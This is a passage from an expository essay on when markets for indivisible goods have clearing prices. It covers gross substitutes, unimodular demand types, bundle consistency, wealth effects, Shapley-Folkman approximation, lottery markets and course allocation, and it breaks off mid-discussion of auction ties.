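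In the last round, Ana's personal price for the apple is $2. The apple would add only $1.50 to the value of her banana, so she stops bidding for it. Ben gets the apple for $1 and Ana gets the banana for free. These prices don't quite clear the market, because Ana would also buy the apple at the $1 Ben pays. With smaller price steps, the apple's final price approaches $1.50, where Ana is indifferent between buying it and not.

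The proof needs gross substitutes because of the rule that offers must stand unless the seller refuses them. Between rounds, the prices a buyer faces rise only for the goods they were refused. Under that condition, some best bundle at the new prices still contains all the other goods they bid for, so the rule never prevents a buyer from bidding for a best bundle. Because offers stand, a good that has attracted an offer always has one from then on. If adding goods never reduces a bundle's value, buyers can start by bidding for everything at zero prices, so every good attracts an offer in the first round.

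The procedure must stop, because every rejection raises a price and nobody bids without limit. When it does, each good has exactly one buyer, and each buyer has a best bundle at their personal prices. A buyer's personal price for a good that someone else bought is at most one step above what that person pays, because it rose only when the seller rejected the buyer's offer for one at least as high. So at the prices paid, nobody could gain more than one step per good by switching bundles.

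Letting the step shrink to zero gives an exact equilibrium. There are only finitely many allocations, so at least one occurs infinitely often, and the corresponding prices converge along some subsequence. Demand has a closed graph, so each buyer's bundle is still a best choice at the limiting prices.

The procedure fails with Lex and Vincent. Vincent keeps bidding for whichever fruit is cheaper, and Lex keeps outbidding him to keep both, so both prices climb to about 50 cents. When the pair costs more than $1, Lex wants to withdraw from both fruits, including the one for which the seller still holds his offer. That fruit then has a price of about 50 cents and no buyer.

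Gul and Stacchetti also show that under gross substitutes, if two price lists clear the market, then so do the list that takes the higher of the two prices for each good and the list that takes the lower. There is therefore a lowest clearing list and a highest one. A good's lowest clearing price is the value that a second copy would add to the economy, and its highest is the value the economy would lose without the good. In Ana and Ben's market, a second apple would go to Ana and add $1.50, while removing the only apple would reduce the total from $7 to $3. The apple's clearing prices therefore run from $1.50 to $4.

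### Why the class cannot be larger

Gul and Stacchetti prove a converse to Kelso and Crawford's theorem. If a buyer violates gross substitutes, one can add unit-demand buyers so that the market has no clearing prices. Gross substitutes is therefore the largest class that contains all unit-demand buyers and guarantees equilibrium.

Yang (2016), in *On the Maximal Domain Theorem*, found a mistake in Gul and Stacchetti's proof. They construct a set of rivals for a buyer whose preferences violate gross substitutes and claim that the market cannot clear, but Yang gives a three-good example that meets their conditions and clears at prices of 2, 1 and 2. Yang's corrected result is stronger in one respect, because a single rival with gross substitutes preferences is enough to prevent equilibrium. Baldwin and colleagues' proof also covers the version with unit-demand rivals, provided there are at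 least as many buyers as goods.

We can apply Yang's construction to the buyer whose value for fruit is capped at $8. Let the rival value the coconut at $4, either the apple or the banana alone at $10, and the two together at $11. These values are the sum of an additive part and a unit-demand part, so they satisfy gross substitutes. The highest possible total value is $19, when the capped buyer gets the coconut and the rival gets the apple and banana. By the first welfare theorem, any equilibrium must have this allocation.

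The rival keeps both the apple and the banana only if neither costs more than $1, and leaves the coconut only if it costs at least $4. At such prices, the capped buyer gains at most $4 from the coconut but at least $6 from the apple and banana, so no prices clear the market.

Gross substitutes is necessary only to guarantee clearing prices for a whole class of buyers. An individual market can clear without it. For example, Lex and Vincent's market clears when Lex values the pair at least twice as much as Vincent values one fruit.

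Lehmann (2020), in *Quality of local equilibria in discrete exchange economies*, points out that gross substitutes preferences have measure zero among all preferences, so an arbitrarily small change in values can take a buyer out of the class. The guarantee of clearing prices is therefore fragile. Lehmann concludes that equilibria are quite rare, but that doesn't follow from the converse theorem, which says only that every buyer outside the class has some set of rivals with whom no prices clear the market. If the market with Lex and Vincent clears, for example, it usually still clears after a small change in their values.

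### Complements that become substitutes

The converse theorem doesn't rule out other classes of preferences that exclude some unit-demand buyers. Ning Sun and Zaifu Yang's *Equilibria and Indivisibilities* (2006) divides the goods into two groups, such as tables and chairs. An equilibrium always exists if every buyer treats goods in the same group as substitutes and goods in different groups as complements.

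We can see why by counting the chairs a buyer gives up instead of the chairs she gets. When tables become more expensive, she wants fewer chairs, so she gives up more of them. If we replace each chair in the second group with the good "giving up this chair", tables and the new goods are substitutes. Baldwin and colleagues note that Sun and Yang's result follows from the substitutes theorem by such a change of units.

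Joseph Greenberg and Shlomo Weber's 1986 work covers a different pattern, in which the goods are arranged in a row and complementarities occur only within consecutive runs. If the row is an apple, a banana and a coconut, a buyer may want the apple and banana, the banana and coconut, or all three, but cannot see the apple and coconut as complements without the banana.

The fruit can instead be sold in bundles that all start at the beginning of the row: the apple alone, the apple and banana, and all three fruits. Buyers may also sell back what they don't want, so a buyer who wants only the banana and coconut buys all three fruits and sells the apple. Every consecutive run is one of these bundles minus at most one other, so when demand changes, buyers trade one bundle for another, as they do with substitutes. The apple and coconut without the banana don't fit this pattern, because a buyer would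 have to buy two bundles and sell one.

### Demand types

Rebundling suggests looking at the directions in which demand can change. *Understanding Preferences* (Baldwin and Klemperer, 2019) classifies preferences by these directions.

At some prices, the bundles in a buyer's demand set all lie on one line. The difference between the two end bundles, divided by the greatest common factor of its entries, is one of the buyer's vectors. For example, Lex can be indifferent between (0,0) and (1,1), which gives the vector (1,1). Vincent can be indifferent between (1,0) and (0,1), which gives (1,−1). A demand type is a list of permitted vectors, each with its negative, and a buyer belongs to the type if all of their vectors are on the list. For buyers who want at most one unit of each good, gross substitutes corresponds to the list of all vectors with at most one +1, at most one −1 and zeros elsewhere.

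A small price change can change demand in ways that aren't on the list, Jagadeesan and Teytelboym point out, although economists often describe the list as covering all such changes. A buyer who values each of two goods separately at $1 buys both if they cost 99 cents each and neither if they cost $1.01 each. Raising both prices from 99 cents to $1.01 crosses two points of indifference at once, so demand changes by (−1,−1), but this buyer's list contains only (1,0), (0,1) and their negatives.

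A list is unimodular if every independent set of its vectors can be extended to a basis of integer vectors with determinant 1 or −1. If there are n goods and the list includes a vector for each good on its own, it is enough to check that any n independent vectors from the list have determinant 1 or −1.

By the unimodularity theorem, a list guarantees clearing prices exactly when it is unimodular. The guarantee covers every feasible supply and every set of quasilinear buyers of that type whose demand sets have no holes, meaning that each demand set contains all the whole-number bundles in its convex hull. The demand sets of a buyer who wants at most one unit of each good never have holes.

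Lex and Vincent's vectors fail the test, since (1,1) and (1,−1) have determinant −2. With three fruits, let each of three buyers want a different pair:

det [ (1,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) ] = 2.

This is the market from the previous section with no clearing prices. If the third buyer instead wants all three fruits, we get

det [ (1,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,1,1) ] = 1.

Including the vectors for single fruits completes the list of consecutive runs of three goods. Any three linearly independent vectors on the list have determinant 1 or −1, so the list passes the test.

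The determinant measures how many whole-number points the vectors miss. At prices of 50 cents, adding each of Lex's two choices to each of Vincent's gives the corners of a diamond with area 2. The supply, (1,1), is in the middle of the diamond, so no pair of choices adds up to it. If the area were 1, the only whole-number points in the diamond would be its corners.

### Why unimodularity closes the gaps

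Every quasilinear market of this kind has pseudo-equilibrium prices, at which supply lies in the convex hull of total demand. Proving the theorem then requires showing that supply is in total demand itself.

At such prices, we can write supply y as a sum of points zʲ, one for each buyer j. Each zʲ is a weighted average of bundles in that buyer's demand set, so it may contain fractions. There may be many such divisions of y. They form a convex set, and we choose one at a corner.

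Each zʲ lies inside some face of the convex hull of buyer j's demand set. The face may be a single point, and any edges it has point along vectors from the list. At a corner division, the directions of different buyers' faces must be independent. Otherwise, the buyers could shift small amounts among themselves in either direction while keeping the total equal to y, so the division would be halfway between two others and not a corner. We can therefore choose one independent set of vectors from the list that spans the directions of all the faces.

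Let wʲ be a corner of buyer j's face. Each corner is a whole-number bundle, so the difference y − Σⱼ wʲ also consists of whole numbers, and it is a combination of the chosen vectors. By Cramer's rule, each coefficient is a whole number divided by a determinant of 1 or −1, so the coefficients are whole numbers too. The same coefficients give each buyer's zʲ − wʲ, so every zʲ is a whole-number bundle. Because demand sets have no holes, each zʲ belongs to buyer j's demand set, and the prices clear the market.

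With Lex and Vincent, we can start from the corners (0,0) and (1,0), which leaves a difference from supply of (0,1). This difference equals half of (1,1) minus half of (1,−1). The halves appear because the matrix with these two vectors as columns has determinant −2.

The same geometry shows why unimodularity is necessary for the guarantee. Suppose n linearly independent vectors have a determinant of 2 or more in absolute value, and each of n buyers is indifferent between two bundles that differ by a different one of these vectors. The convex hull of total demand then contains an integer bundle that is not the sum of any choices the buyers could make. If supply equals that bundle, the market has a pseudo-equilibrium but no equilibrium.

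Danilov, Koshevoy and Murota (2001) give an earlier version of the existence result in *Discrete convexity and equilibria in economies with indivisible goods and money*. They look for classes of whole-number sets without holes that still have no holes when added together. Ordinary convex sets always have this property, so the standard existence proofs don't need to mention it.

Unimodularity covers cases that no rebundling can turn into substitutes. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym take an example from a 2013 paper by Danilov, Koshevoy and Christine Lang, with an apple, a banana, a coconut and a date arranged in a circle. Some buyers want a pair of neighbouring fruits, one wants all four, and one values each fruit separately. The apple-banana and coconut-date pairs together contain the same fruits as the other two pairs, so the four pairs are not independent and their determinant is zero. The whole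 list passes the test, so the guarantee holds here, although it fails for three pairs in a triangle.

Baldwin and Klemperer find that more classes of pure complements than of pure substitutes guarantee equilibrium, which is surprising given how much of the literature focuses on substitutes. But complements guarantee equilibrium only if all the buyers' vectors come from the same unimodular list.

### Consistency between bundles

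A determinant doesn't give much economic intuition for why a market fails. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym restate the condition in terms of substitutes and complements between bundles.

Lex and Vincent disagree about whether the apple and banana are complements or substitutes. In the market with three pairs, no two buyers disagree like this about any two fruits. But some buyers do disagree like this about the goods on sale if the market sells the apple and banana as a bundle, alongside separate apples and coconuts. Buyers can still get a banana by buying the bundle and selling the apple, so rebundling doesn't affect whether the market clears.

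Suppose an apple costs $1, the apple-banana bundle $2 and a coconut $3, and each buyer values their favourite pair at $3. Only the buyer who wants the apple and banana makes a purchase. Now let the coconut's price fall to 50 cents:

- The buyer who wants the banana and coconut buys a coconut and the bundle, and sells an apple.
- The buyer who wants the apple and coconut buys one of each.

When the price of a coconut falls, the first buyer demands fewer separate apples and the second demands more. Apples and coconuts are therefore substitutes for the first buyer and complements for the second, as in the market with Lex and Vincent.

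If the last buyer instead wants all three fruits, then when the coconut gets cheaper, they buy it along with the bundle and don't buy a separate apple. This removes the disagreement, and preferences of this kind guarantee an equilibrium.

Jagadeesan and Teytelboym define a bundling as a basis of bundles whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, where −1 means an opportunity to sell a good. A bundle of this form is relevant if it is an individual good or a change that can occur in some buyer's demand when one price falls. Preferences are bundle-consistent if, in every bundling made from relevant bundles, any two bundles are either substitutes for all buyers or complements for all buyers. When each buyer wants at most one unit of each good, bundle consistency guarantees an equilibrium.

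If buyers may want several units of a good, those units must also be substitutes for one another, a condition called unit consistency. The buyer who wants two concert seats or none violates it. That market has only one kind of good, so no two different goods can be complements, but the two seats are complements for this buyer.

Unit and bundle consistency together describe the same preferences as totally unimodular demand types, in which every square submatrix of the listed vectors has determinant 0, 1 or −1. They therefore guarantee clearing prices in the same markets. The restatement shows that a conflict between substitutes and complements is the only basic obstacle, once one considers bundles and units as well as goods.

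Jagadeesan and Teytelboym also prove that their conditions are necessary for any class of quasilinear preferences that guarantees equilibrium for every supply and meets two requirements. The class must include a buyer who values everything at zero, and adding a fixed non-negative amount to a buyer's value for each good must produce preferences that are also in the class. The theorem does not cover conditions on the whole set of buyers, such as the linear-programming test. It also does not cover a 2015 result by Ozan Candogan, Asuman Ozdaglar and Pablo Parrilo, which guarantees equilibrium for certain tree-shaped patterns of substitutes and complements, but only with restrictions on the total supply.

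### When wealth affects what people buy

Quasilinear buyers want the same goods however rich they are, which is a poor assumption for a good as expensive as a house. Baldwin and colleagues show how to extend the guarantees to buyers whose choices depend on their wealth.

For a buyer and a utility level u, let S(x; u) be the money the buyer needs to reach u when they have bundle x. At prices p, the buyer reaches u most cheaply by choosing the bundle that minimises S(x; u) + p·x. This is the same as maximising −S(x; u) − p·x, which is the problem of a quasilinear buyer who values each bundle x at −S(x; u). Choosing a utility level for every buyer therefore defines an artificial quasilinear market.

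Clearing prices exist for every initial distribution of goods and money if and only if they exist in all of these artificial markets. This theorem, called the equilibrium existence duality, relies on the previous section's assumption about money, which rules out jumps at budget limits.

To go from the artificial markets to the real one, Baldwin and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to choose the utility levels. An imaginary auctioneer raises a buyer's utility level if the buyer spends less than their goods and money are worth, and lowers it if the buyer spends more. At a fixed point, every buyer's spending equals their budget, so the artificial equilibrium is also a real one.

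Kakutani's theorem needs convex sets, which here come from prices rather than bundles. In a quasilinear market, the clearing price lists form a convex set and all support the same efficient allocation. With that allocation fixed, each buyer's spending is linear in prices, so the possible spending levels also form a convex set.

The duality implies that equilibrium exists if all buyers see the goods as net substitutes, even if they don't see them as gross substitutes. Baldwin and colleagues describe Martine, who owns a house and might sell it to buy either a spartan house or a luxurious one. If the price of her own house rises, she becomes richer and may choose the luxurious house instead of the spartan one. Her demand for the spartan house can therefore fall when another price rises, so the houses are not gross substitutes for her. But if we adjust her money to keep her utility constant,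 this effect disappears, so the houses are net substitutes.

An example from Baldwin and colleagues shows that the distinction matters. A buyer scores each outcome by dividing their remaining money by a number that depends on the fruit they hold: 11 with no fruit, 7 with a banana, 4 with an apple and 1 with both. The buyer starts with a banana and $3. At $2 per fruit, they do best by buying an apple, which leaves them with both fruits, $1 and a score of 1. If the apple's price alone rises to $4, they can't afford both fruits and do best by selling the banana, which leaves them with $5 and a score of 5/11.

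A quasilinear buyer who values the pair at $5 and a single fruit at nothing would also switch from both fruits to none. In the previous section, no prices cleared the market when that buyer faced a rival who can use only one fruit and values the apple at $4 and the banana at $3. But if the first buyer instead has the preferences in this example, and the same rival starts with the apple and $3, then prices of $3 for the apple and $2 for the banana clear the market. The first buyer takes the apple, which leaves $2 and a score of 1/2. The rival gains $1 from either fruit and takes the banana.

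With utility held constant, the first buyer behaves differently from the quasilinear one. To reach a score of 5/11, they need $5 with no fruit, about $3.18 with a banana, $1.82 with an apple and $0.45 with both. At $2 per fruit, the cheapest option is an apple alone. When the apple costs $4, the cheapest option is no fruit. The price rise makes them give up the apple, but they don't choose a banana at either price.

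Wealth effects can still make an equilibrium harder to find. Baldwin and colleagues warn that raising the price of a good in high demand may reduce demand for another good through its effect on wealth. An auction that only raises prices can then leave the second good without a buyer, even though clearing prices exist. They suggest collecting sealed bids in a single round and computing prices from them, as the Bank of England does in its Product-Mix Auction.

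## Restoring approximate or random equilibrium with many traders and lotteries

Gross substitutes, unimodularity and bundle consistency guarantee clearing prices by restricting what buyers may want. Another approach is to let buyers want anything and accept a weaker equilibrium, in which supply and demand match only approximately or buyers receive a chance of getting a bundle instead of the bundle itself.

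### Many buyers and a small error

The concert buyer from earlier values two seats at $100 and a single seat at nothing, so the demand set at $50 is {0, 2}. With n identical buyers, total demand at $50 is {0, 2, 4, ..., 2n}. If the number of seats is odd and below 2n, no price clears the market, but at $50 the buyers are willing to take all but one seat. Adding buyers extends the range of total demand but leaves gaps of two seats, so the error is one seat with 3 buyers and 3 seats, and still one seat with 1,001 of each.

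Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman extended this observation to any number of goods in private correspondence, and Ross Starr published their result in *Quasi-equilibria in Markets with Non-convex Preferences* (1969). Suppose there are m goods and y is a point in the convex hull of total demand. The Shapley-Folkman lemma lets us divide y among the buyers so that all but at most m get a bundle from their own demand set, and the rest get weighted averages of bundles in theirs. Starr states the lemma for arbitrary compact sets in *Lecture Notes for February 24, Supplement* (2010).

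The reason is in the proof of the unimodularity theorem, which uses a division of supply at a corner of the set of possible divisions, where the directions of different buyers' faces must be independent. A space with m dimensions has at most m independent directions, so at most m buyers can have a face larger than a single point. Every other buyer's face is a single corner, which is a bundle that buyer demands.

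A theorem bounds the remaining error. The radius of a set is the radius of the smallest ball that contains it. If no buyer's demand set has a radius above L and there are at least m buyers, then total demand contains a point within Euclidean distance L√m of y.

The square root comes from having each exceptional buyer independently draw a bundle at random, using the weights in the buyer's average as probabilities. Each buyer's error has mean zero and expected squared length at most L². Because the draws are independent, the total error has expected squared length at most mL². Some outcome has a squared error no larger than this expected value, so its error has length at most L√m.

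Starr's 1969 paper tightened the bound by replacing the radius of a demand set with its inner radius, which measures only the spread of the bundles needed to form each average. A buyer who is indifferent between all the even numbers of seats from 0 to 100 has a demand set with radius 50. But any number in that range is a weighted average of two neighbouring even numbers, so the inner radius is only 1.

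To apply the Shapley–Folkman theorem to a market, Starr first finds pseudo-equilibrium prices and then moves from supply to a nearby point of total demand. The bound on the distance between the two doesn't depend on the number of buyers, so the error per buyer approaches zero as their number grows. *Shapley–Folkman theorem* (Starr, 2008) lists the existence of approximate equilibrium in large economies with non-convex preferences among the theorem's main uses.

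The bound does depend on the number of goods. Suppose there are m concerts, each with an odd number of seats and its own audience of buyers who want pairs. Each concert is left with one empty seat, so the total error has length √m. This equals the bound, because each demand set has radius 1. A market with many buyers can therefore have a substantial error if it has many goods and few buyers for each.

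Having many buyers also doesn't help if the graph of demand isn't closed. With n copies of one good and 2n buyers who each have a budget of 1/2 in worthless currency, total demand jumps from 2n to zero as the price passes 1/2, so demand differs from supply by n at every price. This gap grows in proportion to the market because all the buyers stop being able to afford the good at the same price.

### A continuum of traders

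The error disappears in a model with a continuum of traders, each of whom is a negligible part of the market. Khan and Sagara (2018), in *Relaxed Large Economies with Infinite-Dimensional Commodity Spaces*, credit the first existence theorem for such economies to a 1966 paper by Robert Aumann. His theorem covers finitely many goods and doesn't assume that preferences are convex.

A concert has a continuum of buyers and one seat per buyer. At $50, each buyer is indifferent between a pair of seats and nothing. If half take a pair and half take nothing, they fill all the seats. Any other fraction could take a pair instead, so average demand can be any number from 0 to 2, although nobody takes a single seat. In the same way, the weights in any average of bundles can be treated as the fractions of buyers who take each bundle. Lyapunov's convexity theorem makes this argument precise, and Starr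 describes the Shapley-Folkman theorem as its discrete counterpart.

With indivisible goods, traders' budgets must also vary. If budgets are equal, all traders still stop buying at the same price, so demand drops to zero all at once. If budgets are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, demand falls gradually as the price rises through that range. With one copy of the good for every two buyers, a price of 0.55 then clears the market.

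A trader's demand can fail to have a closed graph only at prices where some bundle costs exactly as much as they can pay. Traders in this position don't affect total demand if they are a negligible fraction of the population at every price list. If traders start with money as well as indivisible goods, this holds when no positive fraction of them start with exactly the same amount of money. Economists call such endowments dispersed. The assumption isn't needed for quasilinear buyers with no borrowing limit, since their demand always has a closed graph.

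Lyapunov's theorem can fail when there are infinitely many goods. Khan and Sagara show that an equilibrium still exists if the space of traders is richer, a condition they call saturated. They let each trader choose a lottery, find an equilibrium of the resulting economy, and then replace the random choices with definite ones in the same proportions. The last step needs a continuum of traders, but lotteries make demand convex in a finite market too.

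### Buying probabilities

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed a market in probabilities in 1979 for assigning people to positions without using money. There are n people and n goods, and each person must end up with one good. Everyone has a budget of 1 in an artificial currency. At prices pⱼ, person i chooses the probabilities yⱼ of receiving each good to maximise expected utility,

Σⱼ uᵢⱼ yⱼ, subject to Σⱼ yⱼ = 1 and Σⱼ pⱼ yⱼ ≤ 1,

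where uᵢⱼ is person i's utility from good j. The market clears if the probabilities that people buy for each good add up to 1.

Suppose three flatmates have to divide three rooms and have the following utilities:

| | Large room | Medium room | Small room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Emil | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Farah | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Prices of 2, 1 and 0 clear the market. Dana and Emil each buy a 50% chance of the large room and a 50% chance of the small one, and Farah buys the medium room for certain. Their expected utilities are 5, 5 and 8. If they drew the rooms by lot, their expected utilities would be 4, 4 and 6. Everyone ranks the rooms in the same order, so the gain comes entirely from Farah caring less than the others about the difference between the large and medium rooms.

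Nobody prefers another person's lottery, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought it. Demand is convex for the same reason that best replies are convex in Nash's proof. The jump at the budget limit also disappears, because someone who can no longer afford a good outright buys a smaller chance of it instead of dropping it.

The flatmates can't draw their rooms independently, since Dana and Emil might both draw the large one. Instead, a single coin toss can decide which of them gets the large room and which gets the small one. Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, note that a suitable joint lottery always exists when everyone receives at most one good. This follows from the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem, under which any square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted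 average of tables that assign one good to each person.

The theorem doesn't extend to bundles. If each of the three buyers who want different pairs of fruits gets their pair with probability 1/2, this uses exactly the supply on average, but a real allocation can satisfy only one of them. In any lottery over real allocations, the three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5.

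### Nearly equal budgets

A lottery that is fair in advance can also have a very unfair result. Eric Budish raised this concern in his work on how business schools assign course schedules to students. In his example from *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish 2008), two students divide a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. Under two earlier procedures based on probability shares, one student gets the big diamond with probability about 0.83 and otherwise gets nothing.

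His alternative gives every student a definite schedule and nearly the same budget. Suppose two students have budgets of 1.02 and 1, and each can take at most two objects. The market clears at prices of 1.02 for the big diamond, 0.90 for the small diamond, 0.10 for the pretty rock and zero for the ugly rock. The richer student takes the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the other takes the small diamond and the pretty rock. The poorer student may envy the richer one, but would not if we removed the big diamond from the richer student's bundle. If the first student could choose freely, they would take both diamonds.

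Exact clearing prices don't always exist, even with unequal budgets. The published version, Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, therefore proves that an approximate equilibrium exists. Let m be the number of courses and k the largest number that any student may take, with k at most half of m. For any β > 0, there are prices and budgets between 1 and 1 + β such that every student gets the best schedule they can afford, and the clearing error has length at most

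√(2km)/2.

The error in a course with a positive price is the difference between the number of students who demand it and the number of seats. Empty seats in a free course don't count as an error.

Harvard Business School students took 5 of 50 courses a semester, so the bound is √500/2, or about 11. Budish points out that this allows an error of 11 seats in one course or 3 seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats in total. When he computed equilibria from Harvard students' preferences, the errors were substantially smaller.

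The budgets have to differ because students with equal budgets can all become unable to afford a schedule at the same prices. For each student and schedule, the price lists at which the schedule costs exactly the student's budget form a flat surface. A student's demand can change only where prices cross one of these surfaces. With two courses, the surfaces are lines, and if budgets are equal, many students' lines coincide. A tiny generic adjustment for each student and schedule separates the lines so that no more than two meet at any point. With m courses, no more than m surfaces meet at any point.

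Budish first finds prices that exactly clear a convexified version of this perturbed market (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025, *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*). At these prices, at most m students are on the edge of affording something. A further tiny change to one of these students' budgets decides which schedule they get, and these changes must be chosen so that the errors largely cancel. Two schedules of at most k courses differ in at most 2k places, so they are at most √(2k) apart. The m choices can therefore be made with a total error of at most √(2k) × √m/2, which is the bound.

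Budish and Reny (2020), in *An improved bound for the Shapley–Folkman theorem*, noticed that this argument improves the general theorem. If no demand set has a diameter above D, the error is at most D√m/2. A set's diameter is the largest distance between two of its points. Half the diameter is never more than the radius and can be less. For example, for the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, half the diameter is 0.5 and the radius is about 0.58. For the concert buyers, who choose between only two bundles, both are 1, so the bound stays the same.

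The new bound is at most about 30% tighter, and the error per buyer vanishes at the same rate as before. But the difference can matter in a market of practical size. With 100 courses and 5 courses per student, Budish and Reny reduce the bound from about 22 to 15.8, and the largest possible excess demand in a single course falls from 21 students to 15.

### Random budgets

Budish's budgets can be drawn at random, but prices then differ for every draw, so students can miss opportunities to trade chances. Suppose four students each take one course. Two of them rank art first, then biology, chemistry and drama. The other two rank biology first, then art, drama and chemistry. Under Budish's method, the student with the largest budget effectively chooses first, so drawing budgets at random amounts to choosing in random order. Each student in the first pair has a 5/12 chance of art, a 5/12 chance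 of chemistry, and a 1/12 chance each of biology and drama. For the second pair, the probabilities are the other way round. All four would gain if the first pair traded their chances of biology and drama for the second pair's chances of art and chemistry.

Nguyen and colleagues propose using a single price list for all possible budgets. Each student has a probability distribution over budgets and would buy the best bundle they can afford at each one. The prices are an equilibrium if expected demand equals supply for every good with a positive price and doesn't exceed supply for the free goods. In the example, if each budget is uniform on [0, 1], prices of 1/2 for art and biology and zero for the other two courses are an equilibrium. Students in the first pair each get art or chemistry, and those in the second pair each get biology or drama, with probability 1/2 for each course.

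Such an equilibrium exists whenever the budget distributions are continuous. A small change in prices then changes whether a bundle is affordable for only a small range of possible budgets, so expected demand changes only slightly. Dispersed endowments smooth demand in the same way in a continuum of traders, except that here the spread is in one student's possible budgets. The proof raises or lowers each price by the good's expected excess demand, while keeping it between zero and a ceiling. By Brouwer's theorem, this adjustment leaves some price list unchanged. No price in that list is at the ceiling, because the ceiling is set so high that expected demand there is below supply. Every good with a positive price therefore clears in expectation.

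The students' lotteries still have to be combined into whole allocations. Nguyen and colleagues show that if no acceptable bundle contains more than Δ units, there is a joint lottery whose outcomes never exceed the supply of any good by more than Δ − 1 units. When everyone takes at most one unit, Δ − 1 is zero, which agrees with the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem. A school can prevent overfull courses by setting aside Δ − 1 seats in each course before computing the prices.

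With 100 courses and 5 courses per student, Nguyen and colleagues guarantee that no course is more than 4 seats over its capacity, whereas Budish and Reny's bound allows 15 extra students in a single course. But 4 extra students in every course would be an error of length 40, far more than Budish and Reny's bound of 15.8, so neither guarantee implies the other. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee covers only overfull courses, and it doubles to 8 seats if it must cover empty seats as well.

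Their equilibrium gives another way to prove Budish's theorem. Suppose each student's budget is drawn uniformly between 1 and 1 + ε. If every good clears in expectation, supply is in the convex hull of the sums of bundles that the students might buy. By Budish and Reny's theorem, we can then choose one possible bundle for each student so that the total is within √(2Δm)/2 of supply. Each bundle is the student's best choice at some budget in the range, so together they form one of Budish's approximate equilibria.

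All these bounds are useful only if bundles are small compared with supply. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with 20 units of one good and two buyers who each want 100 units or nothing. The demand sets have diameter 100, so Budish and Reny's bound is 50, which is more than the supply. Serving one buyer would exceed supply by 80 and violate the bound. Serving neither buyer satisfies the bound but leaves all 20 units unused.

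Nguyen and colleagues use this example to show that Budish's method can be inefficient, since a lottery could give each buyer a 10% chance of 100 units and use all 20 units on average. But nobody could carry out that lottery with only 20 units. Their own guarantee allows an excess of 99 units here, so it is no more informative.

Random budgets can also be inefficient if the strength of preferences matters, because the method uses only rankings. If the three flatmates have budgets that are uniform on [0, 1], prices of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 give each of them an equal chance of every room. They expect 4, 4 and 6, less than the 5, 5 and 8 they get in Hylland and Zeckhauser's market.

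### The cost of computing the prices

The existence proofs use fixed-point theorems, which don't provide a fast way to find the prices. The usual measure of this difficulty is PPAD-hardness. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, including the problem of approximating a Brouwer fixed point. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem.

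Exact prices in Hylland and Zeckhauser's market can be irrational numbers, so a computer may have to approximate them. In *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) review earlier work showing that finding an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-hard if the permitted error shrinks in proportion to some power of 1/n. They ask what happens if the error is a fixed constant ε, so that, with utilities between 0 and 1, everyone may overspend and fall short of their best expected utility by up to ε each.

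Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in Hylland and Zeckhauser's market is PPAD-hard for some constant ε if a conjecture about circuits with loops is true. The conjecture concerns the task of assigning a number to each point in the circuit so that every gate's output is approximately correct. This task is PPAD-hard if the permitted error is a small enough constant. The conjecture is that it remains PPAD-hard when a small fraction of the gates may be completely wrong.

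Braverman and colleagues also prove hardness without the conjecture if nobody may hold a chance of a good that has a positive price and is worthless to them. Without this restriction, people can use their permitted errors to absorb a small fraction of all the goods, which makes it easier to clear the market artificially. Neither result rules out cruder approximations. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yan and Liu with a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves an error of 1/e, or about 0.37.

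Budish's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if certain errors are allowed, but this approximate equilibrium is also hard to compute. Braverman and colleagues cite a proof that, for some constant limit β on budget inequality and a known bound on the clearing error, finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD.

Garg and colleagues note that finding probabilities that are efficient and free of envy is also PPAD-hard, even without requiring prices. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for a weaker goal, which is to find envy-free probabilities such that no other assignment could multiply everyone's expected utility by more than about 1.45. An earlier algorithm keeps full efficiency, but a person may value someone else's lottery up to twice as much as their own.

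These results concern the hardest possible markets, but a school needs a method that works on its own students' preferences. In 2008, Budish found that several universities were avoiding the problem by treating artificial currency like real money. Students divided a fixed number of points among courses, and each course went to the highest bidders. This made prices easy to find, but students could end up with the wrong courses.

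For example, Alice has 1,000 points and bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 for four courses, in line with how much she values them. The prices turn out to be 900, 250, 100 and 75. She could afford the first and third courses, which are together worth 750 to her. But every bid is below the course's price, so she gets nothing and keeps 1,000 worthless points.

In *Changing the Course Allocation Mechanism at Wharton*, Budish describes the obstacles to using his method at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In theory, students have to report their preferences over every possible schedule, and the computer has to solve an approximate Kakutani fixed-point problem in very many dimensions.

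Wharton's software, Course Match, replaces the fixed-point computation with a heuristic search. It tries many price lists, computes every student's best affordable schedule at each one, and looks for prices with a small clearing error. It then raises the prices of overfull courses until none exceeds its capacity, and slightly increases students' budgets so they can buy the remaining seats.

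## How ties between bids make auction payoffs jump

Wharton's students take course prices as given, but bidders in an auction set the price themselves. This creates a problem even with only one item and no budget limits, a case where a market with given prices always clears.

Suppose the bids are b₁, ..., bₙ. The usual allocation rule is

winner = argmaxᵢ bᵢ,

where argmax means the bidder who makes the highest bid, as opposed to the bid itself. The highest bid changes gradually as people change their bids, but the winner does not. If Bob bids $1 and Alice raises her bid from 99 cents to $1.01, the highest bid rises by one cent and the whole item goes from Bob to Alice. If both bid $1, the argmax contains two bidders and a tie-breaking rule has to choose between them.

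Consider a first-price auction with one rival, who bids r, and a coin toss for ties. A bidder with value v who bids b has an ex post utility of

- 0 if b < r;
- (v − r)/2 on average if b = r;
- v − b if b > r.

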